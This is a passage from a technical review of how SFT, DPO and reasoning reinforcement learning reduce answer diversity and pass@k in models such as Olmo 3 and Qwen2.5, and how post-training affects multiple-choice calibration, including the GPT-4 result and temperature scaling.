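That holds for the open-ended tasks, but on school mathematics, competition algebra and short programs, the final Think model's wording also became less varied. Its score on GSM8K, for example, fell from 0.45 to 0.32. On competition geometry, its wording became slightly more varied. The rise on stories is also partly due to the base model's low starting score. The n-gram score pools all 16 answers, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers it as much as a phrase shared by two stories. Base models tend to fall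 into repetitive loops at low temperatures. The base model scored 0.36 on stories at its recommended sampling settings, with a temperature of 1, against 0.23 at 0.6. Part of the gain in lexical variety probably comes from the end of that repetition.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance, but its entailment-based score stayed at 1.04, which means its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.95. The Think model may still have been giving different opinions in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot distinguish the two.

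### Answers with the reasoning suppressed

Think and Instruct models differ in both format and data. If writing out a chain of reasoning pushes every sample toward the same conclusion, a Think model might give more varied answers without reasoning first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each response. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, by 28 and 32 on the two competition mathematics sets, and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in its output format.

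Their own scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries.

| Final Think model | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum (BBC news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, base model | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.451 |
| Semantic diversity, with reasoning | 0.161 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Semantic diversity, without reasoning | 0.323 | 0.220 | 0.167 |
| Win rate, with reasoning | 38% | 98% | 96% |
| Win rate, without reasoning | 13% | 50% | 74% |

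Without reasoning, the model recovered most of the base model's diversity when summarizing Reddit posts and CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the summaries became much worse, as measured by win rates from a GPT model that compared each one with a reference. The extra variety may consist largely of botched summaries, in which case it has little value. Even so, "no recovery" is not literally accurate for these outputs.

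Suppressing the reasoning hardly raised diversity on mathematics, code and questions about values, and it lowered diversity on HumanEval. For these tasks, this rules out the format at the time of answering as the main cause, but not the format during training. Learning from reasoning traces could have narrowed the final answers even when the model is made to skip its reasoning, and the Think-SFT data has no version without traces to compare. The test also does not show whether the reasoning itself is varied, because the researchers scored only what came after it.

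### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones. Any drop that remains among the correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest of the drop comes from removing errors.

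On IFEval, whose instructions have checkable requirements such as a word limit, the base model scored 0.349 for diversity over all answers and 0.333 over the correct ones. The final Think model scored 0.196 and 0.187. Errors contributed almost nothing to the base model's diversity, so removing them cannot explain the drop. On HumanEval, the base model scored 0.411 over all answers but only 0.123 over the correct ones, and the final Instruct model scored 0.093 and 0.091. Nearly all of the diversity lost on HumanEval was therefore among incorrect programs.

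The researchers estimate that genuine narrowing accounts for 83% of the total on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and under 10% on HumanEval. The ordering is more reliable than the percentages, which depend a good deal on how the scores are averaged. Dividing the average scores they report for the final Think model gives about 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP.

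HumanEval is also the weakest case for this method. The paper gives two accuracy figures for the base model, 1.6% and 18%. In the results with the lower figure, the model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two per problem, so the base model's score covers only a few problems, probably easy ones with little room for different solutions. On MBPP, where the base model was right more often, correct programs became much more alike in structure, and a measure of how much their syntax trees differ fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

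Lower diversity among correct answers still does practical harm when it comes with errors that repeated sampling could otherwise cancel out. A common technique, voting, is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of that difference arises because the Think model had less room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, against 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

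### Data, starting point and distance moved

The claim about data rests mainly on the difference between the 62% of diversity lost at Think-SFT and the 38% lost by Instruct-SFT. Both figures are relative to the base model, but Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT, so diversity first fell to 38% of the base model's level and then rose to 62%. Scores on individual tasks show that this recovery was uneven.

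| Task | Base | Think-SFT | Instruct-SFT | Instruct-DPO | Instruct (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
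| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

SFT has no fixed effect on diversity. Two SFT stages changed it in opposite directions, although each used the same kind of loss and about two million examples. This agrees with the theory that SFT reproduces the spread of its data, and is evidence against any general claim that SFT does or does not cause collapse.

Comparing the released checkpoints doesn't establish which feature of the training data affects diversity. Karouzos and colleagues point to the number of sources, two teachers versus several, and advise developers to use more. But the Instruct data also lacks reasoning traces, covers different tasks and teaches the model to call functions, and any of these could have changed the diversity of its answers. The starting points also differ, and a model that has just lost most of its diversity has more room to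 regain some than a base model does. Isolating the effect of the number of sources would require running SFT twice from the same base model, on the same prompts and in the same format, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in the other. The released checkpoints include no such pair.

The recovery was not always an improvement, either. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Instruct-SFT's summaries beat the reference only 20% of the time, against 97% for Think-SFT and 48% for the base model. DPO then raised the rate to 95% while removing most of the diversity. DPO appears destructive on this task partly because Instruct-SFT had produced many different bad summaries. The loss is more worrying on competition algebra, where DPO cut diversity among correct answers from 0.110 to 0.067 while accuracy fell from 56% to 51%.

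The DPO comparison between the two lines has a similar problem. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct-SFT and only 4 from Think-SFT. The researchers attribute this more to how much diversity SFT had left than to the preference pairs. This is plausible because in a narrow model both the preferred and the rejected answer lie close to what it already writes, and the gradient is small. Still, the pairs were different, and nobody ran the Instruct pairs on Think-SFT. The researchers also observe that both lines end at about the same level, and infer that data affects when a model reaches that level but not the level itself. But the two lines are not independent, since every Instruct model descends from Think-SFT and both lines went through the same kind of RL stage.

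RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO preserves diversity, because most of the RL-Zero models had barely changed from the base model and so would be about as varied anyway. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a GPT judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

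Two of the runs improved substantially on a task, with different effects on diversity. The run rewarded for following instructions raised accuracy on IFEval from 45% to 60%, and diversity there rose from 0.349 to 0.397. The longer code run reached about 66% accuracy on HumanEval, compared with under 3% for the shorter one. Its diversity over all answers stayed at the base model's level, but among correct programs alone it was 0.071, lower than the 0.091 of the final Instruct model, which had been through SFT and DPO. This was the only RL-Zero model that became good at a task it had been failing. It provides the study's closest comparison at similar performance, and the result doesn't favour RL-Zero. However, this is a single task, and a jump that large may come mostly from learning to format a program so that it runs.

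Karouzos and colleagues also rank the rewards by how much diversity they preserve. Code rewards preserve the least (88%) and instruction-following rewards the most (99%). The longer code run doesn't fit this ranking well, because its outputs were more varied than the shorter run's on all eight tasks outside code and reasoning, in some cases by a wide margin.

### Earlier checkpoints, different verdicts

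Studies of the older OLMo models reached different conclusions about how each stage affects diversity. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B on story prompts from Reddit. It found that SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, that DPO reduced it most, and that the reinforcement learning stage in OLMo 2 had little effect. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) also used Reddit story prompts and an OLMo model, but found that SFT had minimal impact on any of its measures, while DPO made sentence structure less varied and vocabulary more varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on general and creative prompts and found that diversity fell at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning stage.

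| Study | What it compares | Temperature | Where diversity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | 16 answers to the same prompt, 15 tasks | 0.6 | Mostly SFT |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | 50 stories per prompt, each with a different opening | 1.0 | SFT and DPO, mostly DPO |
| Guo and colleagues | One story from each of many prompts | 0.6 | DPO, in sentence structure |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | 10 answers to the same prompt | 1.0 | Every stage |

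The result from Guo and colleagues is the easiest to reconcile with the others because it concerns a different quantity. They measured across-input diversity, with one story per prompt, which can stay high even if a model always tells the same story for a given prompt. Karouzos and colleagues write that the loss at Think-SFT challenges the finding of a minimal SFT effect, but both findings can be true of the same model.

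The disagreement with Peeperkorn and colleagues is harder to explain, since they also sampled many stories per prompt. In Olmo 3, SFT accounts for most of the loss of diversity in stories in both lines. One likely reason is that Olmo 3 was trained on 2.3 million SFT examples written by two reasoning models, and the older models were not. The Instruct line might have served as a comparison with broader data, but it inherited its narrow stories from Think-SFT.

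The measures differ too. On scores computed for each prompt separately, Peeperkorn and colleagues found a decline at both SFT and DPO. Their claim that DPO matters most rests mainly on two scores that pool all prompts and compare the output with human stories. One of these, recall, is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. DPO could well lower recall both by making the model stop writing certain kinds of story that people write and by moving its style away from that of Reddit users. The change in style would lower recall even if the model's stories still differed from one another.

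Their prompts also added some variety. A base model asked for a story often produces something else, so to get comparable texts from every checkpoint, they began each of the 50 stories with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings make the stories differ somewhat whatever the model does, so a stage that makes a model choose the same premise every time would appear less harmful than it is. The openings would hide the effect of SFT if that is mainly what it does.

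Temperature alone could reverse the ranking of the stages. Suppose a story can go in two directions, and the base model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. After SFT the split is 80 to 20, and after DPO it is 95 to 5. At temperature 1, the chance that two samples go in different directions is 0.48 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO, so DPO causes the larger drop. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, which turns the splits into 66 to 34, 91 to 9 and 99 to 1. The chances become 0.45, 0.16 and 0.01, so SFT now causes the larger drop, although the models are the same. A low temperature exaggerates the early narrowing and leaves little diversity for later stages to remove.

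Karouzos and colleagues checked their choice of temperature only on the base model. At that temperature, its average semantic diversity was 11% lower than at its recommended settings, which they consider modest next to a loss of 62%. The check doesn't address this problem, because a low temperature most affects a model that is already sharpened. In the example, the lower temperature reduces the base model's diversity by 7% and the SFT model's by almost half.

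The study by Khoriaty and colleagues avoids low temperatures. It places the answers to one prompt in a row and has a base model predict each from the ones before it. If the answers are alike, the last one is easy to predict. The diversity score is how unpredictable the last answer remains, in bits per byte of text, multiplied by a term for how plausible each answer is by itself under the base model. This term stops random noise from counting as diverse.

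This picks up similarities that an embedding might miss, such as a shared structure. But the score also falls when each answer becomes more predictable on its own. Suppose an answer carries 1.0 bit per byte alone and 0.8 given the other answers. The plausibility term is $2^{-1.0} = 0.5$, so the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. If a later stage makes the text plainer, at 0.7 bits alone and 0.5 given the others, the score is $2^{-0.7} \times 0.5 \approx 0.31$. The score falls by almost a quarter, even though the other answers save 0.2 bits per byte in both cases. A decline at every stage may therefore partly reflect plainer text. It can also be consistent with the small effect of reinforcement learning that Peeperkorn and colleagues found for the same model, since the decline at that stage could be very small.

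All these checkpoints are public, so much of the disagreement is easy to resolve. Sampling the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints on the same story prompts, at temperatures of both 0.6 and 1, would show whether DPO's larger role in the older models comes from their training or from how researchers sampled them.

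## Reasoning RL measured by repeated sampling

In the Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning changed the diversity of answers far less than SFT did. Most researchers studying reasoning RL test the narrower question of whether training removes solutions that the model could produce before. They sample up to a thousand answers to each problem and compare pass@k before and after training.

### What pass@k can detect

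Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After reasoning RL, it solves A 95% of the time and B never. The average scores over the two problems are:

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.275 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| After RL | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at three attempts and almost always solves both problems within 64. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems a model can solve at all, so a drop after training at large k means some solutions have become too rare to find, though they may not be gone. If the trained model's chance of solving B on each attempt had dropped to 0.1% instead of zero, it would have a 6% chance of solving B within 64 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024.

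Pass@k also doesn't measure variety among correct answers. All the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, including Think-SFT, which kept only about a third of the base model's semantic diversity on that task.

### Base models overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reasoning RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics runs started from the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The programming and image runs started from models that had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a stronger model's answers. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American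 competition.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The pattern was similar on part of a programming benchmark, where the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

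Yue and colleagues concluded that current reasoning RL makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

Their own controlled runs support a more moderate claim. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection. Scores are in percent.

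| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with five other algorithms, and three of the six slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems. All six slightly beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Their summary, that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k, is therefore too strong for short training runs.

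The optimum for a right-or-wrong reward could not lower pass@k on the training problems, so the training process must have caused the drop in pass@k on those problems. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, even though the penalty should help. Kirk and colleagues' penalty also failed to protect diversity, and neither group explains why.

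### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, and the more attempts it gets, the more likely this is to happen at least once. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model with widely scattered answers might therefore owe part of its lead at large k to luck.

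To address this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

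Luck inflated both models' scores, apparently by similar amounts, but the curves still crossed on the filtered AIME problems. The AIME check covers very few problems, and the researchers did the reading themselves. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

### Gains and losses during overtraining

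Chen and colleagues argue that a model can make real gains while its pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. If one of the eight is right, the model's estimated chance of solving the problem on each attempt is 1/8, so its chance of failing 256 times in a row is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. More training on that problem can make the right answer more reliable, but it can't noticeably improve pass@256. The extra training also concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely, which can make other solutions, including those to other problems, too unlikely to be sampled. Measured by pass@256, most of the updates in a standard run are overtraining.

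The timing of the losses fits this account. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' checkpoints show the same pattern with a different model and dataset.

Chen and colleagues then followed individual problems on three held-out benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After the full training run, the model solved 38 of those but failed 152 that the base model had solved. Random variation between two sets of samples would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain this imbalance. It could explain many of the gains, because the trained model answered 21 of the 38 newly solved problems correctly only once in 256 attempts, and only three of them five or more times.

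Their intervention is stronger evidence that reasoning RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO provides no training signal when every answer is wrong, so they used a rule that makes each wrong answer less likely. This moves probability toward answers the model hasn't tried, some of which may be right. However, the selected problems can include some the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts in training but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

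A simpler remedy is to stop training earlier. In one variant of the training method, stopping after five passes instead of 20 gave a pass@256 of 79.4% on Minerva rather than 77.9%, compared with 80.9% for the base model, but lowered pass@1 by about three points. All these results come from a single run per method on 7B models, and mostly from one training set.

### Longer training on unfamiliar tasks

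In the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to argue for more training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises this side of the debate as the view that a model can discover and reinforce solutions that are new to it, given novel tasks and enough time.

Training time matters because the model has to produce a right answer before a reward can reinforce it. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a run with eight samples per pass and 20 passes has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer. More samples raise that chance, and practice on related problems may raise it too, even before the first reward. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the practical limit depends on how many answers developers have the compute to sample.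 The survey also covers the opposing argument that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any right answer, but this is correct only when the probability of a right answer is exactly zero.

Longer training seems to help in ProRL and to hurt in the runs by Yue, Chen and colleagues. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose that both results hold, but for different tasks. On a task the base model mostly fails, it has little to forget, so newly solved problems raise pass@k. On familiar mathematics, the model can already solve most problems given enough attempts, and forgetting some of them outweighs the gains on hard ones.

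They tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits, where they could control what the network learned first. They trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued with GRPO and a reward of 1 for the right digit. Extra training on common digits lowered pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but it later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random weights showed no decline. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but a digit classifier chooses among ten labels and writes no reasoning. It also suggests a limit to Chen and colleagues' intervention, since training only on unsolved problems could eventually make the model worse at those it already solves.

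The dispute was still open in 2026 but had narrowed. Several groups have found that standard reasoning RL on familiar mathematics lowers pass@k at large k, especially when training continues after accuracy levels off. Yue and colleagues' broader claim, that the base model is an upper bound, has less support. They tested particular training recipes and left open whether scaling up training could take a model past its base.

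### Falling entropy

Researchers often monitor diversity during reasoning RL through policy entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the model's own answers. It usually falls as accuracy rises. Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple curve to the relation, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the model's performance, $H$ is its policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With made-up values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, performance is 0.41 at an entropy of 0.5, 0.57 at 0.1 and 0.60 at zero. A model on this curve that has used up nearly all its entropy has almost nothing left to gain, so its performance can't exceed $b - a$.

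The fit describes how entropy and performance move together in a run, but it doesn't show that lower entropy causes better performance or that every method must follow the same curve. The decline in entropy depends on choices that developers control. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three: the clipping threshold, the use of answers from an older version of the model, and the diversity of the training data. It also finds that tokens with positive advantages, which the update makes more likely, are the main cause of the collapse.

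This agrees with one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. When they gave correct answers only 30% of their usual weight, so that the model learned mostly from its mistakes, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from the base model's 78.5% to 74.6%. A standard policy-gradient method lowered it to 68.7%.

Clipping affects entropy because it limits the relative change in a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.01 stops improving the objective at 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), it prevents entropy collapse, but performance still stalls later. Entropy can also grow until noise overwhelms the training signal, so high entropy doesn't by itself indicate useful variety.

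Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's low entropy explains the crossing curves. They raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, another competition benchmark, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the gap.

### Solutions lost at the first step

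Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where solutions disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share of all correct solutions that a model finds, which pass@k doesn't capture. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and drew 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles.

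| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Zhou and Li report that the share of solutions found fell 67% after step 50. They measure from that step because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format. Measured from the base model, the share rose slightly and pass@256 rose considerably. Either side of the dispute could cite this run, because reinforcement learning first made many more solutions reachable, partly by teaching the format, and then reversed most of that gain.

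The later loss occurred mostly at the start of the answer. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and looked at openings that the final model rarely chose. On its own, the final model completed a solution with the specified opening 1.8% of the time. When the researchers supplied the opening, the rate was 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model. The final model had become better at finishing these solutions, though it now rarely started them. Even with the opening supplied, it failed about four times in five, so the opening wasn't the only obstacle.

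Mixing some of the final model's later layers with the same layers from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. Pass@k can therefore fall because the model samples different solutions, even while much of its underlying ability remains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that, in arithmetic, reasoning RL changes the output distribution but leaves the model's internal representations of errors largely unchanged.

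It is less clear how far the narrowing goes. In the simplest theoretical models of training without a KL penalty, one correct solution eventually gets all the probability. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped the answers to 50 training prompts by the structure of their reasoning and found that they settled into a few rigid patterns rather than just one.

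### What reinforcement learning inherits from SFT

Most reasoning models go through SFT on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and SFT alone can lower pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained the small models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased school and competition problems with solutions. Over ten epochs, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

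Dang and colleagues relate this to how unevenly a model's success rate $\rho$ varies between problems:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

A higher average success rate raises this ceiling, and a wider spread between problems lowers it. The formula is exact at k = 2 but is a poor guide to pass@k at large k. In the example with problems A and B, the term in the large brackets falls from 0.576 to 0.501, so the ceiling rises for every k, yet pass@64 drops by half. The researchers' histograms explain the decline better. As SFT continued, more problems moved toward success rates of 0 or 1, and the model fails to solve those near 0 even with many attempts.

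SFT doesn't always have this effect. When Dang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 114,000 varied questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1, pass@16 and pass@32 eventually rose more slowly but didn't fall. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. A stronger teacher can supply solutions the student would almost never have produced, whereas repeated passes over a small set of familiar problems mainly reinforce one solution to each. Zhou and Li report that an SFT model produced more than twice as many Countdown solutions as their model trained by reinforcement learning.

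If SFT has already reduced a model's diversity, reinforcement learning is unlikely to restore it. Dang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that a basic policy-gradient method, even with a KL penalty, keeps equally good strategies in their initial proportions relative to one another. In their experiments, reinforcement learning on SFT checkpoints sometimes lowered pass@k at large k further.

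They also averaged the weights of the last SFT checkpoint with those of an early one. This recovered almost all the lost pass@k and slightly raised pass@1. Reinforcement learning from the averaged weights then reached higher accuracy with less data than from either an early or a late SFT checkpoint. A reasoning model's gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend partly on how much variety SFT leaves for exploration.

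Reinforcement learning alone seems to reduce diversity only slightly in short runs and more once accuracy has stopped improving. This is consistent with the RL-Zero models keeping 93% of base diversity, since most of them had barely changed. For a model trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, a low pass@k is evidence against reinforcement learning only if the SFT checkpoint scored higher.

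## Calibration of multiple-choice answers and the GPT-4 result

Multiple-choice questions make calibration easy to measure, because the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D can serve as its confidence in each answer. OpenAI used this method for the best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version. Studies that separate the training stages have found more mixed results, though people often cite the GPT-4 result as proof that RLHF ruins calibration.

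### The GPT-4 figure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training. OpenAI binned the probabilities the model gave to all four answer letters on every question and plotted how often the letters in each bin were right. It describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The expected calibration error (ECE) usually quoted for the plots is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

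Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. The base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams. If the same is true of the MMLU questions, post-training changed the model's confidence but barely changed its knowledge.

These ECE values count all four answer letters, which makes them hard to compare with those from most other studies, where only the letter the model chose counts. Suppose a model always gives one letter a probability of 1 and is right 80% of the time. If only the chosen letters count, the ECE is 0.20. If all four count, a quarter of the probabilities are 1, which is 0.20 above the accuracy, and three quarters are 0, although 6.7% of those letters are right. The ECE is then ¼ × 0.20 + ¾ × 0.067 = 0.10. GPT-4's calibration error after post-training might therefore have been about twice as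 large by the more common method.

The plots also can't show which stage harmed calibration. OpenAI states that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withholds further details of the training method. If post-training began with SFT, as it did for InstructGPT, the plots show the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF both harm calibration, but OpenAI didn't test them separately. OpenAI also tested only one model on part of one benchmark. Letter probabilities may not match the confidence that a model states in words or shows across repeated samples.

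### Repair by temperature

Anthropic researchers had reported similar overconfidence a year earlier. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that models trained further on human feedback were overconfident, according to *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023). Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence.

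If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. The order stays the same, so the model picks the same answer with less confidence, and its accuracy doesn't change. In text-davinci-002, a higher temperature produced incoherent text before it restored variety, but here the rescaling covers only the four letters, so invalid answers can't gain probability.

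If a single temperature restores a model's calibration, post-training mostly sharpened the model uniformly. It multiplied the log-ratios between options by about the same factor everywhere, and dividing by that factor reverses this. The model ranks the options as before, so its probabilities still carry information about which answers are doubtful. Typicality bias in the preference data would by itself sharpen a model in this way.

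He and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, and reported the ECE for each MMLU subject. The unweighted average over the 57 subjects fell from 0.174 to 0.112. Calibration improved in 42 subjects and worsened in 15, including all 12 where the ECE had been below 0.11. In professional law the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.08, while in jurisprudence it rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

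If post-training had uniformly sharpened a perfectly calibrated base model, both legal subjects would have needed the same correction. Either post-training sharpened some subjects more than others, or the base model was already better calibrated on some of them. The value of 2.5 also came from a different company's model and may be too high for this one. He et al. then fitted a separate temperature for each subject, using five questions and the base model's own letter probabilities as the target. This lowered the average error to 0.096. Some of the remaining error is due to chance. In a bin of ten answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, the measured accuracy will differ from 60% by about 12 points on average.

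Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature transfers between datasets. They measured four open post-trained models on a mixture of MMLU, medical, science and commonsense questions. For each model they fitted one temperature on questions of the same kind and another with only Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as training data. The table gives the ECE.

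| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions removed roughly half to seven eighths of the calibration error, which supports uniform sharpening within one kind of task. The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the four models. Using Alpaca is a demanding test because its answers are mostly free text, and the right correction for words in a paragraph may differ from that for a single letter.

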